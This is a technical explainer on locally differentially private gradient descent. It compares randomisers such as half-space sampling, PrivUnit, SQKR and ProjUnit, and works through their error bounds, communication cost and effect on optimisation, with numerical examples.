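A single report still estimates the gradient very poorly. If the gradient has length 1, the report's component along it averages 1, with a standard deviation of about 2.5. That standard deviation is about 7.5 with Gaussian noise and about 20 with noise that depends only on length.

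### Estimating a mean

Averaging vectors is the simplest test of a randomiser. If n people hold vectors with mean μ and the learner averages their reports, the expected squared error is exactly (B² − ‖μ‖²)/n. When L = 1, this is at most 16d/(nε²) for ε up to 1. With noise that depends only on length, the corresponding error is about 4d²/(nε²). Here are the errors at d = 100 and ε = 1 for a million people whose vectors have length 1 and a mean close to zero, with δ = 0.00001 for the Gaussian:

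| Randomiser | Expected squared length of report | Squared error of the average | Typical distance from the true mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace noise on each coordinate | 80,000 | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| Noise that depends only on length | 40,400 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Gaussian noise, (ε, δ) guarantee | 5,570 | 0.0056 | 0.075 |
| Half-space sampling | 730 | 0.00073 | 0.027 |
| No randomisation | 1 | 0.000001 | 0.001 |

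If the true mean has length 0.1, the first two methods produce mostly noise, while half-space sampling estimates the mean to within about a quarter of that length. Its error is more than seven times smaller than that of Gaussian noise, despite its stricter privacy guarantee.

Privacy still greatly reduces accuracy. The 2013 paper by Duchi and colleagues describes the loss as a fall in the effective sample size from n to nε²/d, which here is from a million to 10,000. That formula leaves out constants, and with the constant for half-space sampling included, a million reports give about as precise an estimate of the mean as 1,400 unrandomised vectors would.

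Additive noise has a large norm because its density can fall off only slowly in every direction. Sampling does better because it avoids this constraint. In half-space sampling, the density can drop abruptly at the equator, because changing the gradient tilts the equator but doesn't move the sphere.

Half-space sampling also uses the whole privacy allowance in every report. For two opposite gradients of length L, each report changes an observer's odds by a factor of exactly e^ε. At ε = 1 that factor is about 2.7, while noise that depends only on length typically changes the odds by about 10%.

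### Why better averaging cannot rescue Laplace noise

The learner cannot avoid the d²/(nε²) error of Laplace noise by combining the reports differently. Duchi and colleagues prove this by reducing estimation to a guessing problem. The version here uses L = 1 and adds noise of scale s = 2√d/ε to each coordinate.

Suppose that all n people hold the same vector, so the noise is the only source of randomness. The vector is δν/√d, where ν is a list of d entries, each +1 or −1, and δ (here a length, not a privacy parameter) is at most 1. The Varshamov–Gilbert bound from coding theory guarantees that there is a set of at least e^(d/8) such lists in which any two differ in at least a quarter of their places. The corresponding vectors are at least δ apart, so if an estimate is within δ/2 of the truth, the nearest candidate is the right one. An estimator with a squared error far below δ²/4 could therefore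 identify the true vector among e^(d/8) possibilities, which takes roughly d/8 nats of information.

The next step is to bound how much information the reports contain. For two Laplace distributions of scale s whose centres are a distance t apart, the average log-likelihood ratio is

e^(−t/s) + t/s − 1 ≤ t²/(2s²).

Adding this up over the coordinates gives the squared distance between the two vectors, divided by 2s². Any two candidates are at most 2δ apart, so one report provides at most δ²ε²/(2d) nats and n reports provide at most nδ²ε²/(2d). If δ² is a small enough multiple of d²/(nε²), this is less than the required d/8. Any method then often guesses wrong, so its squared error must be of order δ² for at least one candidate. Because δ is capped, the bound stops growing once the error reaches order 1.

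The constants in this proof are too loose to be useful at d = 100, but a direct calculation for the running example gives a similar result. When everyone holds the same vector, the best estimate from a large number of Laplace reports is the median of each coordinate. With a million people, its squared error is 0.04, which is half that of the average but still about 55 times that of half-space sampling.

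The same measure of information explains the missing factor of d. For two opposite gradients of length 1, the average log-likelihood ratio is about ε²/(2d) for a Laplace report, or 0.005 in the running example. For a half-space report, it is about ε²/2 when ε is small and 0.46 at ε = 1.

### When the bound applies to each coordinate

Some losses limit the size of each gradient coordinate but let the gradient's length grow with the dimension d. In the median example, if the learner wants the median of each of the d coordinates, every gradient entry is +1 or −1, so the gradient's length is √d.

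Duchi and colleagues have a version of their method for this case, which samples from the corners of a hypercube. The participant rounds each coordinate separately to L or −L, choosing L with probability ½ + gⱼ/(2L), and then flips the same coin as before. On heads, the report is a random corner of the cube {−B, B}^d that agrees with the rounded gradient in more than half of its coordinates. On tails, it is a random corner that agrees in fewer than half. When d is odd, the two groups are the same size, and the proof of privacy is the one used for the sphere. The report's entries have size

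B = L · (e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1) · 2^(d−1) / C(d−1, (d−1)/2),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Again this grows as √d/ε.

When d is even, some corners agree with a given corner in exactly half of their coordinates. On the sphere, such ties have no area, but on a cube with d = 100 they make up 8% of all corners. Nguyễn, Xiao and colleagues (2016), in *Collecting and Analyzing Data from Smart Device Users with Local Differential Privacy*, discovered the problem when they implemented a version that counts ties as disagreement. Its estimates were biased whenever d was even, and they then found that the method was not private.

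The counterexample has d = 2 and L = 1. For the gradient (1, 1), the "agree" group contains only the corner (B, B), and the other three corners form the "disagree" group. The corner (B, B) has probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) under the gradient (1, 1) but only a third of 1/(1 + e^ε) under (−1, −1). The ratio is 3e^ε, which exceeds the privacy limit of e^ε. At ε = 1, the ratio is about 8 and the limit is about 2.7. *Locally Differentially Private Data Collection and Analysis* (2019) proves that the method is private for odd d but not for even d.

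The error is smaller in high dimensions. With d = 100 and ε = 1, the ratio is about 3.2, and the average report is 14% longer than the gradient. This bias is harmless for gradient descent because it has the same effect as a slightly larger step size, but the privacy violation is not harmless.

Nguyễn and colleagues correct the coin's probability of heads to e^ε·K/((e^ε − 1)K + 2^d), where K is the number of corners in the smaller group. In the running example this is 0.70 instead of 0.73, and B is about 26L. Another solution is to add a dummy coordinate that is always zero, which makes d odd and B about 27L.

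Duchi and colleagues' *Minimax Optimal Procedures* and the pseudocode in *Collecting and Analyzing Multidimensional Data with Local Differential Privacy* (2019) put the ties in both groups. This removes the bias but not the privacy problem. A tied corner can come up whichever way the coin lands, so it is 1 + e^ε times as likely as a corner that is only in the "disagree" group. At ε = 1 the ratio is 3.7, so the true ε is about 1.3.

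Splitting the cube in the middle is also not quite optimal. *Privacy Aware Learning* allows the threshold to move, and with d = 100 and ε = 1 the best rule puts a corner in the "agree" group only if it matches the gradient in at least 52 coordinates. This lowers B from 26.2L to 25.2L and the squared length of the reports by about 7%.

The choice of randomiser should depend on which bound holds. If no gradient is longer than L, its entries are also at most L, so the cube method works, but the cube's reports have a squared length of about 68,600L², against 730L² for half-space sampling. If only the individual entries are bounded by L, the gradient can be as long as 10L, and half-space sampling gives about 73,200L², slightly worse than the cube. The cube's main advantage is that no entry of a report exceeds about 26L, while half-space sampling occasionally produces much larger ones. Duchi and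 colleagues need this limit for mirror descent, a relative of gradient descent whose error depends on the largest entry when the parameters have a bounded sum of absolute values.

For other purposes, a simpler method gives shorter reports. Nguyễn and colleagues have each participant pick one coordinate at random and apply randomised response to it, sending ±d·L·(e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1) for that coordinate and zero for the others. In the running example, the squared length is about 46,800L², roughly a third less than for the cube. The estimated means were also slightly more accurate in the group's experiments. The optimality result in *Privacy Aware Learning* still holds, because it covers only reports that stay inside a fixed box, and the single non-zero entry here has size 216L, far outside the box that the cube method needs. Duchi and colleagues left open whether learning could be faster if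 the randomiser had to limit only a report's expected squared error, not its maximum size.

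## What changes when the privacy parameter is large or messages must be short?

Half-space sampling works well only when ε is small. As ε grows, its coin becomes nearly certain, landing heads 99.97% of the time at ε = 8, but the participant still draws the report from half of the sphere. In 100 dimensions this keeps the report's length B above 12.5L, so its squared length never falls below 156L². At ε = 4 the squared length is 168L², so a participant who raises ε from 4 to 8 gives up a lot of privacy for almost no accuracy.

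### A smaller target on the sphere

Bhowmick, Duchi and colleagues (2018), in *Protection Against Reconstruction and Its Applications in Private Federated Learning*, replaced the half-sphere with a smaller cap. Their randomiser, PrivUnit, privatises the gradient's direction, u = g/‖g‖. It has two settings, a height γ and a probability p:

1. Flip a coin that lands heads with probability p.
2. On heads, draw a point uniformly from the cap, the part of the unit sphere whose height in the direction of u is at least γ. On tails, draw it uniformly from the rest of the sphere.
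3. Multiply the point by a fixed number B, chosen so that the average report equals u.

With γ = 0 this is half-space sampling. To find its ε in general, let κ be the share of the sphere's area that the cap covers. Compared with a uniform draw, a point inside the cap is p/κ times as likely, and a point outside it (1 − p)/(1 − κ) times. Changing the gradient moves the cap, so the likelihood of a given report changes by at most the ratio of these two numbers. Taking logarithms gives

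ε = ln(p/(1 − p)) + ln((1 − κ)/κ).

The coin uses the first part of the budget, and making the cap smaller than a half-sphere uses the second. A half-sphere has κ = ½, so the whole budget goes to the coin.

At a given ε, the best cap has its edge exactly at the average height of the reports, so B = 1/γ. Every point inside the cap is e^ε times as likely as every point outside, and widening the cap by a thin slice at its edge raises the average height only if the slice is higher than the current average.

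The table gives the expected squared length of a report at d = 100 for gradients of length 1, with δ = 0.00001 for the Gaussian:

| ε | Gaussian noise | Half-space sampling | PrivUnit | Share of the sphere in the best cap | Chance of landing in it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,570 | 730 | 630 | 35% | 59% |
| 4 | 467 | 168 | 44 | 6.6% | 79% |
| 8 | 144 | 157 | 14 | 0.3% | 90% |
| 16 | 47 | 156 | 5.3 | 0.0003% | 96% |

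At ε = 1, PrivUnit's cap improves on half-space sampling by only about 14%. At ε = 8, half-space sampling is worse than Gaussian noise, and PrivUnit is about ten times better than either. A million PrivUnit reports give a mean estimate about as precise as one from 73,000 unrandomised vectors, compared with 6,400 for half-space sampling.

Bhowmick and colleagues prove that the expected squared error of a report is of order d/min(ε, ε²). For small ε, the 1/ε² factor comes from the coin, as before. For large ε, the privacy budget allows a cap covering about e^(−ε) of the sphere. The share of the sphere above height γ is roughly e^(−dγ²/2), so γ is near √(2ε/d) and B² is near d/(2ε).

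### The gradient's length

PrivUnit randomises only the gradient's direction. The length is also private, so Bhowmick and colleagues randomise it separately, with its own privacy budget ε. The participant divides the range from 0 to the maximum length into k equal steps, randomly rounds the length to a neighbouring level so that its expected value is unchanged, and applies randomised response to the k + 1 levels. The learner shifts and rescales the result to remove the bias. With k about e^(ε/3), the mean squared error shrinks as e^(−2ε/3). The final gradient estimate is the randomised direction times the randomised length, and it is unbiased because the two factors are unbiased and independent. The total budget is the sum of the budgets for direction and length.

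Short gradients then tend to produce short reports, whereas half-space sampling sends a report of length B even for a gradient of zero. This helps when most gradients are much shorter than the bound L. But the neural-network experiments used an ε of 10 for the length, far more than the running example's total. With a small privacy budget, it is better to round the gradient to length L, or to append a coordinate that brings its length to exactly L.

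### Is a large ε still private?

At ε = 8, the definition allows a report to change an observer's odds between two candidate values by a factor of up to about 3,000. Bhowmick and colleagues concede that the usual interpretation of the definition, as a limit on how well an observer can tell two known values apart, becomes "almost vacuous" when ε is much larger than 1. They argue that this interpretation assumes an observer who has already narrowed the person's data down to two possibilities. They instead consider a curious onlooker, such as an employee of the company training the model, who sees individual reports but knows little about the people who sent them and wants to reconstruct their data.

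Suppose that, before seeing the report, an onlooker's best guess has at most a probability π of being close enough to the truth to count as a reconstruction. By Bayes' rule, an ε-LDP report raises this probability to at most e^ε·π, which is still small for large e^ε if π is tiny enough.

For data with many dimensions, π can be extremely small. Suppose the onlooker wants the direction of a vector with k coordinates and initially considers all directions equally likely. The chance that a fixed guess has a cosine of at least a with the true direction is at most (1 − a²)^(k/2). With k = 100 and a = ½, this is about six in ten million. A report at ε = 8 raises the chance to at most 0.17%, but at ε = 16 the bound exceeds 1 and so gives no guarantee. With k = 1,000, even ε = 100 would leave the chance below one in 10^19. The tolerable ε therefore grows with the dimension of what the onlooker wants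 to reconstruct. The paper's experiments with neural networks used ε from 50 to 5,000 for the direction.

Text messages need more care because people's vocabularies are predictable. The recommendation is that a phone take part only once it has many distinct messages, and that ε be at most a small fraction of that number.

The argument fails when the onlooker already knows a lot. In logistic regression, flipping a person's label reverses the direction of their gradient. An onlooker who knows someone's features and wants the label, such as a diagnosis, only has to choose between two opposite directions. With PrivUnit at ε = 8 and d = 100, the report lands in the true cap 90% of the time and almost never in the opposite one, so the onlooker can guess the label correctly about 95% of the time from the direction alone. The reconstruction guarantee doesn't rule this out, because the onlooker started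 with an even chance of being right.

Bhowmick and colleagues respond with a second layer of protection. The learner shortens any report that exceeds a fixed length and adds Gaussian noise to the average, which gives the published model a central privacy guarantee with a small ε (1.9 in one experiment, assuming a population of ten million). They agree that only a small ε protects against a powerful outsider who studies the finished model, and the second layer provides this. But it does not protect against an insider, an intruder or a court that has background knowledge and obtains the individual reports, which is the threat that local privacy is meant to remove. Later authors justify ε between 4 and 12 partly by shuffling, which removes senders' identities from the reports before the learner sees them.

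### The best possible randomiser

Asi, Feldman and Talwar (2022) proved in *Optimal Algorithms for Mean Estimation under Local Differential Privacy* that PrivUnit is exactly optimal among non-interactive ε-LDP methods that give an unbiased estimate of the mean of n unit vectors. PrivUnit with the best γ and p, followed by plain averaging, has a worst-case expected squared error no larger than that of any other such method.

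The proof starts from an arbitrary method and simplifies it without making it worse. Plain averaging can replace any other way of combining the reports, because each participant can send the expected final estimate, averaged over the values the others might hold. Rotating the vector at random before randomising it, and undoing the rotation afterwards, makes the error the same for every direction. If the reports vary in length, reports of some lengths point towards the gradient more reliably than others, so the randomiser can use only the best length. The remaining problem is to find the density on a sphere that gives a random point the greatest average height, given that the density's highest value is at most e^ε times its lowest. The solution to this linear program takes only the two extreme values, with the higher one covering the top of the sphere, which is the density PrivUnit uses.

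In the running example, no unbiased ε-LDP randomiser can have an expected squared length below about 630L² for gradients of length L. Sending occasional long reports cannot lower this minimum, because a fixed length is optimal. The theorem does not cover biased methods, which can sometimes reduce the total error by introducing a small systematic error.

Asi and colleagues also introduced PrivUnitG, which replaces the random point on the sphere with a vector of independent normal numbers, each with variance 1/d. In high dimensions, the vector's length is almost always close to 1. The best settings no longer depend on d, which makes them easy to compute, and the error approaches PrivUnit's as d grows. Asi and colleagues estimate numerically that the error settles at about 0.614·d/ε for large ε. The edge-of-the-cap rule gives this constant at ε near 40 and a slow decline towards ½ as ε increases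 further.

PrivUnit is optimal for a fixed ε per report, but a different randomiser can be better under a different criterion. *Shuffling-Aware Optimization for Private Vector Mean Estimation* (2026) studies reports that will be shuffled. It proves that, in one limiting case, the leading constant in PrivUnit's error stays bounded away from 1 whatever the height of the cap, so a randomiser designed for shuffling could have lower error.

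### Sending about ε bits

A PrivUnit report contains one number for each model parameter. At 32 bits per number, the report takes 400 bytes in the running example but 4 megabytes for a model with a million parameters. Most of this is randomness. Bhowmick and colleagues describe a privacy level of ε as roughly equivalent to letting a participant communicate at most ε bits about their data.

Compressing the finished report with a standard method is a mistake. Chen, Kairouz and Özgür (2020), in *Breaking the Communication-Privacy-Accuracy Trilemma*, calculated that running PrivUnit and then an optimal compressor gives an error that grows as d², although each step alone gives an error proportional to d. They designed a method that compresses first, called Subsampled and Quantized Kashin's Response (SQKR):

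1. The participant rewrites the gradient as a combination of slightly more than d fixed vectors, in such a way that no coefficient is larger than a constant times 1/√d. Such a combination, known as Kashin's representation, always exists.
2. They round each coefficient at random to the positive or negative limit, keeping its average correct. Each coefficient is now a single bit.
3. They pick about ε of these bits at random, using random numbers shared with the learner.
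4. They apply randomised response to the chosen bits as a group and send the result.

Spreading the gradient evenly across its coordinates in the first step matters because the participant sends only a small part of it. If one coordinate held most of the gradient, a random sample would usually miss it.

With messages of b bits, the smallest possible mean squared error is of order d/(n·min(ε, ε², b)). The tighter constraint, privacy or message length, determines this order, and the other does not affect it. At ε = 1, one bit is enough. For example, the learner asks whether the rounded 37th coefficient is positive, and the participant answers truthfully with probability 73%, much as in Warner's survey.

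The learner also has to know which bits a participant chose. Without shared random numbers, the participant must send the position of each chosen bit, which takes about seven more bits per position when d = 100. Chen and colleagues show that participants don't need to send positions when the data are random draws from a population and the learner wants the population's mean, because the learner can assign the positions beforehand.

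### Sending a seed instead of a vector

SQKR has the best dependence on d, ε and n, but its constant factor is large. *Lossless Compression of Efficient Private Local Randomizers* (Feldman and Talwar, 2021) reports that SQKR's variance is nearly five times that of PrivUnit at typical settings. The paper's alternative is to compress PrivUnit, with almost no loss.

The method uses a pseudorandom generator, which expands a short string of bits, the seed, into a long string that looks random. The phone draws a seed and expands it into a candidate report, such as a uniformly random point on the sphere. It accepts the candidate with a probability proportional to how many times likelier that point is under PrivUnit than under a uniform draw, and otherwise tries another seed. It then sends the accepted seed, and the learner expands it into the same point.

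The generator's seed typically takes less than 1,024 bits, however many parameters the model has. The accuracy and privacy guarantees assume that no efficient test can distinguish the generator's output from true randomness. Phones that generate privacy noise already rely on much the same assumption. For a variant of local differential privacy that compares each report with a fixed reference distribution, Feldman and Talwar also prove that even a bad generator at most doubles ε.

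This approach runs slowly on the phone when ε is large. It accepts one candidate in e^ε on average, so it needs about three tries at ε = 1, 3,000 at ε = 8 and 160,000 at ε = 12, and each try generates a vector of d numbers. Feldman and Talwar suggest sending several reports with ε of at most 1 each, which is faster but less accurate. At d = 100, the average of eight half-space reports at ε = 1 has a squared error of about 91, while a single PrivUnit report at ε = 8 has an error of about 13.

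*Fast Optimal Locally Private Mean Estimation via Random Projections* (Asi, Feldman and colleagues, 2023) removes the factor of e^ε by shrinking the vector first. In its method, ProjUnit, the phone projects the gradient's direction onto a random subspace of k dimensions, rescales the result to length 1 and runs PrivUnitG there. The phone sends the k numbers that PrivUnitG outputs and a seed that identifies the subspace. The learner maps each report back to d dimensions and averages them.

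Projecting a d-dimensional vector to k dimensions loses most of it and adds variance of about d/k. But privacy already adds variance of order d/ε, so the extra is negligible when k is much larger than ε. In simulations with 32,768 dimensions and ε = 10, k = 1,000 was enough to match PrivUnitG. At that k, a report for a million parameters takes 4 to 8 kilobytes instead of 4 megabytes. A fast version of the projection runs on the phone in time proportional to d log d, regardless of ε.

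Rescaling the projected vector introduces a small bias, which does not shrink as more people take part. The ProjUnit paper shows that this bias is negligible for high-dimensional models and also gives a nearly unbiased version. The running example gains nothing from ProjUnit because it has only 100 dimensions.

### Rounding as the only noise

In these methods the participant rounds or compresses and then relies on a separate randomiser for privacy. Zhang, Kui and colleagues (2026), in *Local Differential Privacy via Dynamic Quantization in Distributed Online Stochastic Optimization*, use random rounding as the randomiser. Their setting has no central learner, and a network of computers, each with its own stream of data, trains a shared model by exchanging messages with neighbours. Each computer rounds every number it sends up or down at random to a multiple of some step size, so that the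 rounded value is correct on average.

Adding noise normally forces a choice between strong privacy and exact convergence. Zhang and colleagues avoid this trade-off by shrinking the rounding step over time, so the error fades and the model converges to the optimum. Each computer averages its gradient over all the data it has received so far, so each data point's influence on the gradient also fades. They prove that the privacy guarantee holds over an infinite run. An earlier scheme that rounded to three levels kept each message private, but its guarantee for the whole run weakened until it gave no protection.

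The guarantee is (0, δ)-LDP, whereas PrivUnit satisfies ε-LDP. Random rounding cannot satisfy ε-LDP for any finite ε. A number exactly on the grid never rounds up, while a slightly larger one sometimes does, so seeing the higher value rules out the first number. Under (0, δ)-LDP, changing one data point can change the probability of any outcome by at most δ. A randomiser that publishes a person's raw data with probability δ, and otherwise sends nothing, also satisfies this definition. With a million participants, δ would have to be well below one in a million to make it unlikely that such a randomiser publishes anyone's data.

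## Why does noise in every gradient slow the optimisation?

The randomisers compared so far differ in the expected squared length of their reports, which largely determines how well stochastic gradient descent can do. The standard guarantee for a convex loss requires of the reports only that they are unbiased and that their expected squared length is at most B².

### From one step to a million

Let θ* be the best point in Θ. The learner takes the step θₜ₊₁ = Π(θₜ − ηZₜ). Because θ* lies in Θ, the projection Π never increases the distance to it, so expanding the square gives

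‖θₜ₊₁ − θ*‖² ≤ ‖θₜ − θ*‖² − 2η⟨Zₜ, θₜ − θ*⟩ + η²‖Zₜ‖².

Now average over the participant's data and coin flips. The report Zₜ averages to the gradient of the risk at θₜ, and for a convex risk the inner product of that gradient with θₜ − θ* is at least the excess risk, R(θₜ) − R(θ*). Therefore

E‖θₜ₊₁ − θ*‖² ≤ E‖θₜ − θ*‖² − 2η·E[R(θₜ) − R(θ*)] + η²B².

The middle term is the progress made by the step. The last term is the cost of the noise, and the learner pays it at every step, even when θₜ is already at θ*. Adding up n such inequalities cancels all the distances except the first and the last. If the learner starts at the centre of Θ, the first squared distance is at most R², so

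average excess risk ≤ R²/(2ηn) + ηB²/2.

By convexity, the average of the θₜ also satisfies this bound. Larger steps reduce the first term, which comes from starting away from the optimum, but increase the second, which comes from noise. The two terms are equal at η = R/(B√n), where the bound is RB/√n.

Without randomisation, B is L and the bound in the running example is 0.001·LR. Half-space sampling raises B to about 27L and the bound to 0.027·LR. Choosing the centre of Θ, which requires no data, gives an excess risk of at most LR. The table applies the same formula to the other randomisers at d = 100 and ε = 1, with δ = 0.00001 for the Gaussian.

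| Randomiser | Expected squared length of report | Excess risk with a million people | People needed for 0.01·LR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1·L² | 0.001·LR | 10,000 |
| PrivUnit | 630·L² | 0.025·LR | 6.3 million |
| Half-space sampling | 730·L² | 0.027·LR | 7.3 million |
| Gaussian noise, (ε, δ) guarantee | 5,570·L² | 0.075·LR | 56 million |
| Noise that depends only on length | 40,400·L² | 0.20·LR | 404 million |
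| Laplace noise on each coordinate | 80,000·L² | 0.28·LR | 800 million |

The bound depends on n and B only through n/B², so n reports are about as informative as nL²/B² clean gradients. In the running example that is about 1,400, the same effective sample size as for estimating a mean. Since B² grows like L²d/ε², the effective sample size is again of order nε²/d, and the excess risk is of order LR√d/(ε√n). *Privacy Aware Learning*, by Duchi and colleagues, gives the same rate for stochastic gradient descent. To keep the excess risk fixed, the learner needs four times as many people when a small ε is halved and twice as many when the number of parameters doubles. To match the non-private 0.001·LR, it would need about 730 million participants.

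### Why wandering does harm

At the best step size, each half-space report moves θ by R/1,000. On average, at most R/27,000 of that movement is in the direction of the gradient, and the rest is random. Over a million steps, the random parts partly cancel and add up to a distance of about R, while a steady gradient of length L would move θ by 37R if nothing stopped it. The movement along the gradient therefore exceeds the random movement only because the run is long.

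Jun and Orabona (2019), in *Parameter-Free Online Convex Optimization with Sub-Exponential Noise*, point out that for linear losses the expected error of ordinary gradient descent need not grow with the noise. The gradient of a linear loss is the same everywhere, so without projection, random detours change neither the later gradients nor the average position. The harm comes from curvature and from projection at the edge of Θ. On a curved loss, equal detours in opposite directions do not cancel, because both raise the loss. Jun and Orabona prove that for general convex losses no method can avoid an error that grows with the size of the noise.

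### A step size that suits clean gradients

Using c times the best step size multiplies the bound by (c + 1/c)/2, with or without privacy. A step size ten times too large or too small therefore multiplies the bound by about five, raising the non-private bound from 0.001·LR to 0.005·LR and the private one from 0.027·LR to 0.14·LR.

The most likely mistake is to keep a step size that worked on clean gradients. In the running example that step is R/(1,000L), which is 27 times too large for half-space reports. With that step, the starting-point term is only 0.0005·LR, but the noise term is 730·LR/2,000, so the bound is about 0.37·LR.

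More data does not fix this if the step size stays constant, because the noise term ηB²/2 does not depend on n. With a quadratic risk, (h/2)‖θ − θ*‖², each step multiplies the distance to θ* by 1 − ηh and adds noise of length about ηB. These two effects balance when the expected squared distance is about ηB²/(2h), which corresponds to an excess risk of ηB²/4. From then on, θ fluctuates around the optimum at that level. In the running example, the excess risk of the last θ levels off at about 0.18·LR with the clean step size. Halving the step size halves this level, but the effect of the starting point then takes twice as long to fade.

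### What averaging and batching can do

Averaging the θₜ removes the floor for a quadratic risk. Write Wₜ for the random part of the report, so that the update without projection is

θₜ₊₁ − θₜ = −η(h(θₜ − θ*) + Wₜ).

Summing over n steps and dividing by ηhn gives

average of (θₜ − θ*) = −(1/h)·(average of Wₜ) + (θ₁ − θₙ₊₁)/(ηhn).

The last term shrinks toward zero as n grows, leaving the average of n independent noise vectors. This average has an expected squared length of about B²/n, so the squared error of the averaged θ is about B²/(h²n) whatever the step size. The individual θₜ still fluctuate, but their errors largely cancel in the average.

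For other risks the cancellation is imperfect. If the slope changes faster on one side of θ* than on the other, θ spends more time on the flatter side, and the average settles slightly to that side. This shift is proportional to ηB², so at the same step size it is about 730 times larger with half-space sampling than with clean gradients. It shrinks as n grows only if the step size shrinks too.

Averaging also suffers from including the early θₜ, from before the method had made any progress. A common remedy is to start averaging halfway through the run.

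Batching the reports of b people divides the squared noise in each step by b, but the learner takes only n/b steps, and the bound becomes approximately

R·√(bL² + B²)/√n.

In the running example, batches of 100 raise the bound from 0.027·LR to 0.029·LR and let the learner take steps 94 times as large. At a batch size of about 730, the bound is 1.4 times its original value. Batching saves time and makes training steadier, but it cannot reduce the number of people needed, because the noise in the average of all the reports is the same however the learner groups them.

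### Curvature

The bound RB/√n holds for every convex loss, so it ignores the shape of any particular one. Near the optimum, the shape matters a good deal. Boris Polyak and Anatoli Juditsky proved in 1992 that, with suitably shrinking steps, the averaged θ is approximately normal around θ* with covariance

A⁻¹SA⁻¹/n,

where A is the matrix of second derivatives of the risk at θ*, and S is the covariance of the gradients there. Xie and colleagues extended this to locally private gradients. With Gaussian noise, S becomes S + (4L²/μ²)I, where I is the identity matrix and μ is their privacy parameter, and they call the added term the "cost of privacy". In the running example, it adds about 56L² to the variance of each coordinate of the gradient. Half-space sampling gives a smaller matrix with a simpler form. Replacing a point on the sphere with its opposite leaves the products of its coordinates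 unchanged, so the reports have the same second moments as uniform points on the sphere. S then becomes exactly (B²/d)I, or 7.3L² per coordinate, whatever the gradients were.

The two factors of A⁻¹ amplify this noise in directions where the risk is flat. In a direction where the risk has curvature h, private noise with variance s² per coordinate adds s²/(h²n) to the variance of the estimate. Without privacy, flat directions increase the variance less. In a correctly specified logistic regression, S equals A, so the gradients are also small in flat directions and the variance is 1/(hn). The randomiser adds equal noise in every direction, so the private noise does not shrink in the flat ones.

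Suppose a logistic regression has feature vectors of length 1 spread evenly over the 100 directions, and roughly balanced labels. The curvature is then about 0.0025 in every direction. With a million people, each coefficient has a standard error of about 0.02 without privacy and about 1.1 with half-space sampling, so a true coefficient of 1 would be hard to tell from zero. The effective sample size for estimating coefficients is about 340 people, well below the 1,400 given by the general bound.

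A learner who publishes coefficients should also publish their uncertainty, and Xie and colleagues give two ways to estimate it during the run. The plug-in method estimates A and S and inserts them into the formula. This takes more private information from each participant, which weakens the guarantee from μ to √3·μ. The noise that the paper adds to these matrices also shrinks as 1/n, a rate that a trusted party could achieve by randomising only the finished matrix. If participants randomised their own matrices, the noise in the average would shrink only as 1/√n. The second method, random scaling, avoids both problems. It gauges uncertainty from the spread of the running averages around the final average, with no further loss of privacy because the learner already has all the θₜ. The resulting statistic has a known distribution that does not involve A or S.

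### Rates for a finite number of people

The normal approximation describes the limit of large n, but Shi and colleagues derived bounds that hold for finite n, with step sizes that shrink as ηₜ = η·t^(−α). The first two results columns below assume a strongly convex risk, and the last two assume only a convex risk that attains its minimum.

| α | Squared distance to θ*, last θ | Squared distance to θ*, average θ | Excess risk, last θ | Excess risk, average θ |
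|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | n^(−1/3) | n^(−2/3) | slower than any power of n | n^(−1/3) |
| 1/2 | n^(−1/2) | n^(−1), up to logarithms | n^(−1/4) | n^(−1/2), up to logarithms |
| 2/3 | n^(−2/3) | n^(−1) | n^(−1/3) | n^(−1/3) |

At α = 0, the bound on the last θ doesn't shrink, which is the error floor again. At α = 1, the steps shrink so fast that θ may stop short of the optimum. The averaged θ at α = 1/2 has the best rate in both settings. Shi and colleagues also single out α = 1/3 for reducing the excess risk. Averaging improves most on the last θ at that value, but the averaged θ still has a larger error there than at α = 1/2.

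The privacy noise multiplies the rate in all these bounds by a constant. For Gaussian noise the constant grows as d/ε², and for Laplace noise the paper gives d³(ln d)²/ε². The Laplace figure is too pessimistic, since the expected squared length of the noise is exactly 8L²d²/ε². The bounds also use the largest noise of any participant, so one person who chooses a very small ε makes the guarantee worse for everybody, even though their one report has little effect on the result.

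### Losses that are not convex

Neural networks have non-convex losses, and no general guarantee says that gradient descent finds the best parameters. The usual substitute is to show that it reaches points where the gradient is small. Suppose the gradient of the risk changes by at most M per unit of distance, and the starting risk exceeds the lowest possible by D. One step without projection then satisfies

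E[R(θₜ₊₁)] ≤ E[R(θₜ)] − η·E‖∇R(θₜ)‖² + Mη²B²/2.

Summing over n steps and choosing the best η bounds the average squared gradient by B·√(2MD/n). This bound is again proportional to B/√n, so non-convex training has the same effective sample size, n/730 in the running example. If clipping gives the reports a bias of length at most β, the bound gains an extra β² term that does not shrink as participants are added.

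*DP-FedSOFIM* (2026) proves a convergence result for federated learning, in which many devices train one model without sharing their raw data. The method rescales the noisy updates using an estimate of the loss's curvature. It is guaranteed to converge to a neighbourhood of points with zero gradient, and the size of that neighbourhood depends on clipping bias and privacy noise. The guarantee does not cover finding the global minimum of a deep network.

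A zero gradient can also mark a saddle point, where the loss falls away in some directions. Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Second-Order Convergence in Private Stochastic Non-Convex Optimization*, prove that private gradient descent can reach approximate local minima. They found that earlier analyses gave incorrect error rates because they overlooked the variance of the gradients during escape from saddle points. Their method uses the distance θ has moved to detect escape, so it needs no second derivatives. It also removes a final step in which earlier methods used part of the privacy budget to choose the best of many candidate models, which is especially damaging when the data are distributed and the model is large.

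### Learning without a step size to tune

The best step size is R/(B√n). The learner knows n and can work out B from the randomiser, but it knows R only if it has set a limit on the parameters in advance. Otherwise, R is the unknown distance from the start to θ*. If the learner guesses 1 and the distance is 10, the bound is about five times the bound for the best step size.

Without privacy, people can try several step sizes, but under local privacy each trial needs either separate participants or part of each participant's privacy budget. If the learner in the running example tries ten step sizes on separate groups of 100,000 people, the best bound rises from 0.027·LR to 0.086·LR. If all the participants instead take part in all ten trials, with ε = 0.1 per trial, it rises to 0.25·LR. Comparing the ten models also uses more private data.

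Jun and Orabona (2019) avoid the trials in *Parameter-Free Locally Differentially Private Stochastic Subgradient Descent* with BANCO, the Betting Algorithm for Noisy Coins. BANCO writes θ as a magnitude m times a vector q of length at most 1, and learns the two separately. The unknown distance doesn't matter for q, so ordinary projected gradient descent works, with a step size set by the total squared length of the reports so far.

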